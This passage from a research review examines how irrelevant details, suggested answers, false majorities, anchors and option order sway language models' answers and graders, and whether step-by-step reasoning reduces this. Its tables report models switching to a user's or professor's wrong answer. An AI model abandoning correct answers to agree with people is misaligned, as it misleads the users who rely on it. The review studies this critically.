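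Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chats and 48.0 with hard distractors. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had the largest loss, 80.6%, as its average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard distractors. These averages are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest scores, and one of the DeepSeek model's eleven scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss with hard distractors is 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary average.

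The hard distractors may not all be neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those for the mathematics, science and social-bias questions, and its instructions suggested including typical pitfalls and near-miss reasoning, which could make a passage favour an answer. Models also filtered the examples, removing 2.7% of them. The random documents and chats are better tests of neutral text, and their effects were often smaller. DeepSeek-R1's score on the social-bias questions fell from 93.0 to 87.0 with random documents and to 33.7 with hard distractors. The larger fall came from the hard distractors, although Lee and colleagues cite it as evidence of the effect of random text.

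They deliberately left out models that don't reason, so these losses measure sensitivity only.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine models medical case reports one observation at a time. After each observation, the model could wait for more or commit to one of ten diagnoses. The researchers inserted either clinically irrelevant text or a repeat of something the model had already read. Neither added new information about the diagnosis, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

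Feng and colleagues did switch reasoning on and off in seven of the models, but they did so to study when the models committed to a diagnosis. With reasoning on, the models committed before the evidence was sufficient in at least 94% of cases. Qwen3-32B did so in 99.6% of cases, up from 35.3% with reasoning off, and its diagnostic accuracy fell from 59.2% to 13.9%. Early commitment would complicate any test of how reasoning interacts with irrelevant text, because a model that commits early never reads what comes later and might seem resistant to a distractor it didn't reach.

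### Whether length causes the errors

Lee and colleagues also collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark they compared.

Even so, length may be a symptom of an error rather than its cause. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the distractor catches the model on 30% of attempts. It then writes 3,000 tokens and is right 40% of the time. On the other attempts, it writes 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. Among five attempts, the chance that at least one is long is

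$$1-0.7^5=0.83$$

The longest of the five is then right 48% of the time, and the shortest 90%. Accuracy falls with length, although the extra tokens had no effect and the distractor caused every additional error.

Other results from the study fit this account. As a distractor's wording became more similar to the question, answers became longer and less accurate. Similarity could have caused both changes. The distractor's length didn't make answers longer.

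Assigning a reasoning budget gives better evidence than sorting responses by length, and the two methods often disagree. In the counting task, sorting made extra reasoning look harmful for Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, but none of these got worse with a larger assigned budget. Only the Claude models got worse with more reasoning under both methods. The disagreement isn't conclusive, because larger budgets increased reasoning only modestly, and an effect of length could be hard to see over such a small range. Even so, the pattern in *Lost in the Noise* comes from sorting alone, so it doesn't show that a smaller budget would have prevented the errors.

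Distractors can also lower accuracy without making the reasoning much longer. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes tests on models that read both images and text. Irrelevant text in the question made the reasoning longer and less accurate. Irrelevant objects in the image, or irrelevant words printed on it, lowered accuracy but changed the length of the reasoning little.

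What a model writes about a distractor may matter more than how much it writes. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compares reasoning models with the base models they were trained from. The reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant visual details more often, particularly in answers that those details had turned wrong. This is weak evidence that written reasoning caused the failures, because a model can mention a detail to dismiss it, and the two groups differ in training.

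### Irrelevant text with and without reasoning

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, ran the full crossed design on 6,828 school science questions. They used Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, two small models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Before each question, the model read either no added text or one or two short passages that were helpful, irrelevant or misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the passages, which were of similar length. For a question about whether a sentence is an example of paradox or apostrophe, an irrelevant passage defined hyperbole, while a misleading one gave a false definition of paradox.

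The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the first passage of each kind or both irrelevant passages. The last column shows the interaction, calculated from the published scores. A negative interaction means the added text did more harm, or less good, when the model reasoned.

| Model and added text | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
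| Qwen, one irrelevant passage | −0.8 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, two irrelevant passages | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Qwen, one misleading passage | −10.2 | −16.4 | −6.2 |
| Hunyuan, one irrelevant passage | +3.2 | −0.6 | −3.7 |
| Hunyuan, two irrelevant passages | +2.9 | −0.6 | −3.5 |
| Hunyuan, one misleading passage | −0.4 | −11.9 | −11.5 |

The interaction is clear for misleading passages, which present false evidence rather than neutral facts, but it is small and harder to interpret for irrelevant ones. If the four scores were independent, Qwen's interaction would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the result for one passage could be due to chance. Hunyuan's interaction is too large to be explained by chance, but it arises mostly because irrelevant passages improved the model's direct answers. Some of those passages may not have been wholly irrelevant, or any text on the subject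 may have helped the model recall relevant facts.

Something other than irrelevance may also have lowered Qwen's accuracy. When Qwen reasoned, one of the two helpful passages lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, more than either irrelevant passage did. In the paradox example, this helpful passage correctly defined apostrophe, a wrong option.

The extra harm to Qwen with reasoning looks larger as a proportion of its errors than in percentage points. With reasoning, one irrelevant passage raised the error rate from 3.8% to 5.3%, an increase of about 39%. Without reasoning, it raised the rate from 13.7% to 14.5%, an increase of 6%. But with the irrelevant passage present, Qwen was still about nine points more accurate with reasoning than without it. Reasoning is therefore the better choice for a user who wants the most right answers, even if it makes the model slightly more distractible.

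The true interactions may be larger than those in the table if some of the direct answers contained reasoning. Ariel and colleagues found that nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons of direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting.

Another crossed experiment suggests the opposite. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, asked more than 20 models for probabilities in stories where two independent causes can produce one effect. Some prompts also contained irrelevant text, either the meaningless filler "lorem ipsum" or a sentence from a different story. The models either answered with only a number or reasoned first.

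The stories don't say how common or how strong each cause is, so no single probability is correct. The researchers instead checked whether the judgements were consistent. One check was explaining away. If a lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. For causes *C*₁ and *C*₂ and effect *E*, they measured

$$EA=P(C_1\mid E,\text{not }C_2)-P(C_1\mid E,C_2)$$

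Irrelevant text reduced this difference in many models, and chain-of-thought prompting largely restored it. As another check, the researchers fitted a simple causal model to a language model's answers on ten of the eleven tasks and used it to predict the answer on the eleventh. Chain-of-thought prompting made these predictions more accurate, most of all when the prompts contained irrelevant text. By both checks, chain-of-thought prompting reduced the influence of irrelevant text for many models.

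This benefit varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became much more stable with chain-of-thought prompting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same judgements in every condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned even when asked for only a number. More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate, since a model can apply the wrong assumptions consistently.

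Dettki and colleagues compared the models with 48 undergraduates who had judged the same stories in an earlier study. The students showed weak explaining away, with a difference of about 0.1, and most models showed much more. But the students never saw the versions with irrelevant text, so the comparison can't show whether that text would have distracted them more than it distracted the models.

The type of irrelevant text may explain why the two crossed experiments disagree. Filler and sentences from another story are easy to recognise as irrelevant, and a model that reasons can ignore them. Zhao and colleagues' passages were about the subject of the question, like the on-topic sentences that harmed performance most in GSM-IC. The detail about Robert's tennis is closer to these passages, because it describes the same student as the hours of study. The two experiments also used different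 models and measures, so testing this explanation requires an experiment that varies the type of text while keeping the questions the same.

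## Cues that favour a particular answer

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that small changes to a prompt could steer a model towards a wrong answer while it reasoned step by step. The user could suggest the wrong answer, or arrange the worked examples so that the correct option was always (A). *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes these results and extends the test to nine kinds of cue.

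Researchers gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions, told it to think step by step, and measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to that option. They then trained the model to ignore cues, using only one type of cue in training, a suggested answer. For each training question, the model first reasoned without the cue and was then trained to write the same reasoning with the cue present. The table shows the effects of six cues in percentage points.

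| Cue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| An argument for the wrong option | 67 | 59 |
| A black square beside the correct options in the examples and beside a wrong one in the question | 52 | 21 |
| The same question shown earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 10 |
| A wrong answer planted as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 25 |
| A suggestion from the user | 23 | 3 |
| An irrelevant fact about the wrong option | 14 | 6 |

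The irrelevant fact is the cue most like Robert's tennis. In one version, the prompt mentioned that option B began with L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet, and warned that this might not matter. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which reuses several of these cues, describes this one as the mere presence of salient information attached to an option. The irrelevant fact still had a measurable effect. An argument for the wrong option had almost five times the effect, even though the user admitted not knowing whether it was correct. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copied flawed steps from the argument into its own reasoning, which would also explain why the training barely helped.

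Some of the improvement came simply from extra training. The effect of suggestions also fell, from 23 points to 16, in a control model trained on its own answers to questions without cues. More importantly, GPT-3.5 was reasoning throughout, so the figures don't show whether reasoning changed the effect of the cues.

### Suggested answers with and without reasoning

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, made the missing comparison between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. They gave six models about 3,000 questions with known answers, some from school and university subjects. Each model answered both ways, with a prompt that contained no suggested answer, a tentative suggestion from the user, or a suggestion attributed to a Stanford professor. The suggested answer was always wrong and different from the model's original one, although a real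 professor's opinion would be good evidence. The table shows how often each model switched to the suggested answer on questions it had originally got right.

| Model | User's suggestion, direct | User's suggestion, reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct | Professor's suggestion, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
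| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

Reasoning made five of the models less likely to adopt the suggestion, in some cases by a large margin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more likely to adopt the suggestion from either source, and the same happened on questions it had originally got wrong. Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally reduces the influence of suggestions, which is fair for this group but does not hold for every model. The o3-mini figures are hard to interpret because o3-mini is a reasoning model and may have reasoned in both conditions.

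Another of their results seems to contradict the table. Reasoning improved accuracy by less when there was a suggestion than when there was none. This can happen because a model that gets more questions right has more right answers to lose. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly without reasoning, and a suggestion makes it abandon 40% of those correct answers. With reasoning, it answers 80% correctly and abandons 20% of those (all figures are invented). The suggestion then lowers accuracy by 12 points without reasoning and 16 points with it, even though reasoning halves the chance of abandoning a correct answer. The switching rate is therefore a better measure than the fall in accuracy of how much weight the model gives to the suggestion.

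Models also switched more often when their original answer was wrong, in all but one of the 24 comparisons, perhaps because they were more often guessing. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises a similar finding for arbitrary numbers: models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate, while confident models can resist even when they are wrong. If reasoning makes a model more confident, that alone could make it less sensitive to suggestions, whether or not the reasoning mentions them.

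The effect of cues on answers given without reasoning varies so much that there is no standard baseline for judging whether reasoning reduces it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports tests of four kinds of cue on questions that models otherwise answered correctly. The researchers read each answer from the model's probabilities before the model could write any reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions gave the answer favoured by the cue between 4% and 98% of the time.

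There is little evidence that longer reasoning better protects models from agreeing with a user's wrong answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, found only a weak correlation between the length of the reasoning and such agreement. The correlation was positive for some models and kinds of pressure and negative for others.

### False majorities and distracted graders

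People often use language models to grade other models' answers. If a grader reads a false claim that most people prefer one of the answers, the claim should not affect the grade. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps graders ignore such claims.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models, acting as graders, with related models without a separate reasoning stage. The researchers told the graders that a majority favoured the wrong answer. On one set of answer pairs that people had ranked, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73% to 37%. The researchers concluded that reasoning models were no more robust than ordinary ones on such preference data.

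In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a single small model, Qwen 3 4B, with its reasoning on and off. They told it that 90% of people believed one of the answers was better. They found that reasoning made its verdicts more consistent, both when they used this cue and when they used several others.

The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the researchers added the claim about the majority. Each figure from Wang and colleagues is an average over four preference datasets or two school subjects.

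| Models compared | Task | Ordinary model or reasoning off | Reasoning model or reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Preferences | 66.5% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and its R1 version | Preferences | 60.8% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Maths and chemistry | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and its R1 version | Maths and chemistry | 59.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Grading benchmark | 86.6% | 91.8% |

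The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. On the preference data, the reasoning model kept its verdict more often than its non-reasoning counterpart in seven of eight comparisons. The reasoning models do look worse when compared with GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model that kept about 90% of its verdicts. But the study doesn't include a reasoning version of GPT-4o, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

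The Llama models on maths and chemistry are the real exception. However, the claim about the majority barely changed the reasoning version's accuracy, which stayed at 37% in maths and went from 34% to 36% in chemistry. These questions had ten options, and the researchers used a temperature of 0.7, so a model that gets only a third of them right will often change its answer even if the prompt stays the same. The low figure may therefore reflect random changes rather than the false majority. (The table leaves out history and psychology because both reasoning models have identical published figures for the two subjects, which looks like a copying error.)

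Random changes also make the positive result harder to interpret, because Jayarao and colleagues did not report how often Qwen changed its verdict when they simply repeated the prompt. On the benchmark's reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and code, turning reasoning on raised Qwen's accuracy from 77% to 96%, and a model that can work out the right answer will give it more consistently with or without a cue. Those tasks also had the largest gain in consistency under the false majority, from 84.5% to 95.5%, compared with a rise from 92.2% to 93.4% on ordinary chat. Reasoning probably helps graders most when they can check the answer for themselves, but it's unclear how much of the gain comes from giving the majority less weight.

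Because Qwen had the same parameters in both conditions, its experiment is still the cleaner test of reasoning, although it covers one small model.

Both teams also inserted facts with no bearing on quality. When Jayarao and colleagues told the grader that one of the assistants volunteered at an animal shelter, reasoning raised consistency from 89.2% to 93.8%. Another cue, the name of the supposed author, was an exception. For instance, when the prompt attributed an answer to ChatGPT, reasoning lowered consistency on the hardest chat comparisons from 85.7% to 83.7%.

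Wang and colleagues attached an irrelevant sentence, such as one about going hiking at the weekend, to either the correct answer or the wrong one. On one preference dataset, DeepSeek-V3 was right 40% of the time when the sentence was attached to the correct answer and 90% when it was attached to the wrong one. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 56% and 82%. Both models were less likely to choose an answer when the sentence was attached to it, but the effect was smaller for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model.

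A cue can also push a grader in the opposite direction from what the experimenter expects. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) added fabricated citations to answers, which might have made the answers look more authoritative. When a citation changed a grader's verdict, the verdict moved away from the answer with the citation 89% of the time. An experimenter who counts only verdicts that move towards the answer with the citation would miss most of the citation's influence.

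Text that merely sounds like reasoning can be a cue too. Wang and colleagues found that inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers made DeepSeek models more likely to prefer the second. DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning stage, also showed this pattern. The researchers suspect that the models treated the first answer as a draft and the second as the conclusion.

The researchers also tried to reduce the effect of false majorities with instructions and examples. On one preference dataset, telling graders to check themselves for bias raised average accuracy from 47% to 57%, while a prompt that named the likely biases raised it to 66%. Five worked examples of unbiased grading raised it to 74%. But average accuracy without a false majority was only 64%, so the examples must have done more than cancel the cue's effect. To find out how much the examples reduced that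 effect, the researchers would also have needed to test them without a false majority.

### Anchoring

An anchor is a number that pulls an estimate towards itself. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested models with two kinds of anchor in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. For 60 questions, they first asked whether the answer was above or below a given number (for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords) and then asked for an estimate. For 40 others, they put an unrelated number before the question. For example, they might mention that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then ask how much a pelican weighs.

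For the first kind, they compared estimates after a high anchor with estimates after a low one:

$$\text{anchor index}=\left|\frac{\text{median estimate}_{\text{high}}-\text{median estimate}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}-\text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers called a question anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. For unrelated numbers, the difference had to be significant and the estimate had to change by more than 20% on average.

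Anchoring affected between 22% and 61% of questions, depending on the model. Two reasoning models had the lowest rates, Qwen3-235B at 22% and DeepSeek-R1 at 25%, but GPT-4o was close, at 27%. The reasoning models were also much larger than most of the others, and the researchers ran Qwen3 only 30 times per question instead of 100, which made a significant difference harder to detect. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence that reasoning itself reduced anchoring.

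Huang and colleagues also tried several remedies on two small ordinary models. One was to ask the model to think carefully. Another was to have the model first write down a standard for answering the question and then use it to give an estimate. The table shows the share of questions on which the models' answers were anchored.

| Model and remedy | Above-or-below questions | Unrelated numbers | All questions |
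|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no remedy | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "think carefully" | 38.3% | 34.3% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two stages | 19.0% | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no remedy | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, "think carefully" | 46.7% | 37.5% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two stages | 34.5% | 50.0% | 40.8% |

The two-stage method helped both models on the above-or-below questions, so their description of reasoning as the best of these partial remedies holds there. But it didn't help Qwen overall, and both models became more susceptible to unrelated numbers. The slot machine tests irrelevance more clearly, because someone who asks about 2,500 fjords may seem to be hinting at a plausible figure. The increase in susceptibility may partly reflect extra randomness, because the 20% threshold counts changes in either direction. Still, the results don't show that reasoning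 generally protects a model from arbitrary numbers.

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) found that chain-of-thought prompting didn't reliably reduce the effect of anchors. They used questions from a forecasting game, on topics such as the weather and share prices. On 12 of the questions, the anchor was a high or low prediction attributed to an expert. With chain-of-thought prompting, the gap between answers after high and low anchors narrowed on eight questions for GPT-4 but widened on seven for GPT-4o. Telling the models to ignore the expert didn't reliably help either. Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better when the anchors lay on either side of its original answer, because their effects roughly cancelled.

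In Kraishan's study of reasoning budgets, seven models responded to five management scenarios for each of six biases, including anchoring. The models chose from scales of 7 or 11 options, and the bias score was the average shift caused by the irrelevant feature, divided by the length of the scale. A positive score meant that the models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's usually do.

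Reasoning models' bias scores, ignoring direction, were 0.031 higher on average than those of their ordinary counterparts (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074, p = .157). The difference is not reliable, and the interval makes a large average benefit from reasoning unlikely. But the average combines very different tests, so it could obscure a reduction in anchoring. It also includes loss aversion, where a large score is not clearly an error. Most models moved in the opposite direction from people on that test, and Kraishan notes that an agent maximising expected value would do the same.

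For anchoring alone, Kraishan found no reliable decline as models used more reasoning tokens. With only five anchoring scenarios, though, Kraishan could easily have missed a modest decline. All seven models moved towards the anchor, by an average of 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale, which was a large and consistent effect (d = 1.89).

Kraishan also tested a simpler instruction, telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, by an average of 0.015, or about a tenth of the anchoring effect. The reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). A test that counts only the direction of each change gives p = .063 even when all five scenarios improve.

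Kraishan added the instruction only to prompts that contained an anchor, so restating numbers may have changed the models' choices in general rather than weakened the anchor's effect.

Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor, an arbitrary number, less often on questions where it had little effect. But hard questions may lead to both more mentions and more anchoring, so this doesn't show that mentioning an anchor increases its influence.

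### The order of the options

The order in which options are listed should have no bearing on which one is better. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. They showed every pair in both orders so that they could distinguish a preference for a portfolio from a preference for whichever was listed first. They then had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing.

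The table gives the position bias as the log-odds of choosing the first option when both are equally attractive. Zero means no bias, and a negative value means a bias towards the second option. The last two columns divide the bias by the strength of each model's response to the portfolios, which shows roughly how many percentage points of expected return being listed first was worth.

| Model | Bias, direct | Bias, reasoning | Worth in return, direct | Worth in return, reasoning |
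|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

For Llama, the change in log-odds means that reasoning raised the chance of picking the first of two equally good portfolios from 54% to 93%. This exaggerates the growth in its position bias, because reasoning also made Llama respond more strongly to the portfolios themselves. Even after adjusting for that, being listed first influenced Llama's choice about three times as much with reasoning as without it. The bias also grew for Ministral and Gemma, with or without this adjustment.

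Qwen's change of sign is less informative. Without reasoning, its bias was 0.30 on the main set of portfolio pairs but −0.97 on a randomly chosen set. Its preference for the first or second position evidently depended on the portfolios being compared, so reasoning may not have caused the reversal. Buchanan and Foster also give no margins of error for the biases measured with reasoning.

Order mattered mainly in close decisions. In a separate test with direct answers, when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, seven models always chose it. Position determined 14% of choices when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were equally attractive according to the model's estimated preferences. The order is therefore unlikely to lead an investor to an obviously bad portfolio, but it may decide between two reasonable ones.

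This may explain why Jayarao and colleagues found the opposite for graders. With reasoning, 91.3% of Qwen 3 4B's verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers changed, up from 83.4% without it. Most of that gain came from the reasoning tasks, where consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, while on ordinary chat it stayed at 95.3%. A grader that works out which mathematical answer is correct doesn't need to rely on position, but a model choosing between two equally good portfolios has no correct answer to find.

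Comparing two options directly may also strengthen other preferences. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of tests for social bias, chain-of-thought prompting significantly increased models' preferences for particular options when they had to choose between two. When they considered the options separately, reasoning made a significant difference for at most two models on each of two benchmarks. When a model judges job applicants, for example, it may therefore matter whether it rates each one alone or picks the better of two.

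## Sympathy, narration and other extraneous factors in moral and legal verdicts

Nobody can mark a model wrong for giving a hungry child three dollars instead of four, so experiments on moral verdicts depend on the experimenters' judgement about which details should make no difference, such as a victim's name or the weather on the day of a quarrel. That judgement is harder to make for moral verdicts than for arithmetic problems.

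### Donations to a named child

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) adapted the experiments about Rokia, the hungry girl in Mali, for language models. Ten experiments on 16 models produced 51,955 usable replies. In most of the experiments, the model has an imaginary $5 from completing a survey and can donate any whole-dollar amount of it to Save the Children. Some prompts describe Rokia or one of four other children, and others give statistics about hunger affecting millions of people.

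One experiment, with 8,238 replies, tested each of these two kinds of prompt under four conditions. The first had no instruction to reason. The second told the model to "think step-by-step about the situation, the impact of your donation", the number of people it could help and the best use of charitable money. The third told it to think step by step about how the victims feel, what they suffer and how the money would change their lives. The fourth, which was utilitarian, told it to consider lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare.

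The table shows the average donations. The effect size *d* is the gap divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much donations vary within a condition.

| Instruction | Named child | Statistical victims | Gap | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| Standard step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| Victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
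| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

The standard instruction to think step by step widened the gap between donations to the named child and donations to statistical victims by 25 cents, almost entirely by increasing donations to the child. The utilitarian version narrowed the gap by 25 cents, leaving no reliable difference, because it raised donations to statistical victims by 40 cents and donations to the child by only 15. The standard instruction already mentioned the number of people helped and the best use of money, which makes its result more surprising. A bare "Let's think step by step" might have had a different effect from either.

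It isn't clear that written reasoning caused the change. The prompt also told the model to reply in an exact format, with the donation first and a brief explanation last. An ordinary model that followed this format would have written the amount before any reasoning, so the step-by-step instruction could have affected the amount only as extra words in the prompt. Some models may have ignored the format, though, and others reason before their visible reply. Raiyan suggests that each reasoning step adds to the sympathy in the previous one, but acknowledges that nobody has yet checked this against the reasoning texts. The condition without a step-by-step instruction also asked for a brief explanation after the donation, so every condition asked for some justification.

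The average also hides large differences between models. Raiyan gives separate results under the standard instruction for only three of them. The effect size (*d*) was 6.37 for Llama 3 70B Instruct, −1.10 for GPT-OSS-20B and zero for IBM's Granite. Llama's figure is so large mostly because of the $5 limit. It gave the named child $5 almost every time, so its donations hardly varied, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation produces a huge *d*. A gap of one dollar gives a *d* of 1 if the standard deviation is a dollar, but more than 6 if it is 16 cents.

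The limit can also hide an effect. In the basic experiment, which had no step-by-step instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave $5 every time. Excluding these two models raised the experiment's pooled effect from 0.22 to 0.27.

### Whether reasoning models reverse the effect

Raiyan also reports that reasoning-specialised models reversed the effect. In the basic experiment, *d* ranged across the 16 models from −0.85, for a reasoning-specialised model, to 1.56. The table shows eight of these models, with results for both temperatures combined and for each separately.

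| Model | Combined | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

The table doesn't support a general rule about reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 also reason before answering, and all three gave more to the named child overall. GPT-5.2 had the lowest figure, favouring the named child at one temperature and the statistical victims at the other. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the most closely matched pair, and they differed in the direction Raiyan describes, but they also differ in training.

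These figures rest on less evidence than that number of replies would normally provide. Most models answered 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, 50 for each kind of victim. Yet every average is an exact multiple of 20 cents, except for one model without instruction training. We would expect this if there were five descriptions of each kind of victim and a model gave the same amount every time it saw the same description. If so, each average reflects five independent answers rather than 50, and the reported p-values, which were calculated from every reply, are far too small. GPT-5.2's reversal could then depend on how it responded to a few descriptions.

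### A name, a story and a nationality

The two kinds of text differ in much more than a name. Rokia's description says that the donation will change her life and that the charity will help feed and educate her. The statistics describe a disaster without explaining what $5 would do about it. A donor could reasonably prefer the first appeal because it offers a clearer benefit, so the gap is not purely a response to irrelevant evidence.

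Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of irrelevant details. In one, Raiyan started with a bare description of a child and added details one at a time. Stating the child's age raised donations by 38 cents, the largest increase. Adding her sex, name and home city then lowered the average to $3.27, and only a full story about her life brought it back up to $3.62.

In the other, one child or eight children needed treatment for malnutrition and illness. Adding names and life stories raised the models' average donation from $3.33 to $3.59 for one child and from $3.13 to $3.59 for eight, so with the stories they gave as much for one child as for eight, although the number of children should count. These texts would be better for testing reasoning than the original ones, because adding the stories leaves the danger roughly the same. Raiyan used only the original texts when varying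 the instruction to reason.

Explaining the bias to the models did not remove it. When Raiyan gave some of them the short lesson from the human experiments, donations to named children stayed the same and donations to statistical victims fell by 18 cents, so the gap grew from 36 cents to 54. A stronger version called the preference irrational and told models to give where the money would do the most good, but a clear gap remained. Preliminary tasks had more effect. Models given five sums to solve first donated $2.84 to named children, compared with $3.35 for models first given questions about feelings. Donations to statistical victims hardly differed. There was no condition without a preliminary task, so it's unclear whether the sums reduced sympathy or the questions about feelings increased it.

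A last experiment tested whether nationality mattered. The models gave an average of $4.08 to a sick girl in the United States and $3.80 to one in Mali, although the Malian girl weighed less and arguably needed more help. Most of this preference came from GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the American girl and $2.76 to the Malian one. Nationality made little difference when the prompt gave only statistics. Raiyan did not vary the reasoning here either. The models saw one child at a time, so the stronger preferences that *To Compare, or Not to Compare* reports for direct choices between two options may not apply.

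### Who was at fault

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) took 2,939 of these posts from early 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to alter each one in 11 ways. Four ordinary models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or asked for more information. The models gave their verdict before writing a paragraph of explanation. The table shows how often an alteration changed the verdict.

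| Alteration | Example | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence added | The weather was warm for the season | 8.1% |
| Sentence removed | The narrator's height and weight | 7.9% |
| Trivial detail changed | The conversation took place over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Comment on the narrator or the other party | Most people say the narrator overreacted | 9.1% to 12.1% |
| First-person rewrite without Reddit terms | "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
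| Third-person rewrite | The narrator becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |

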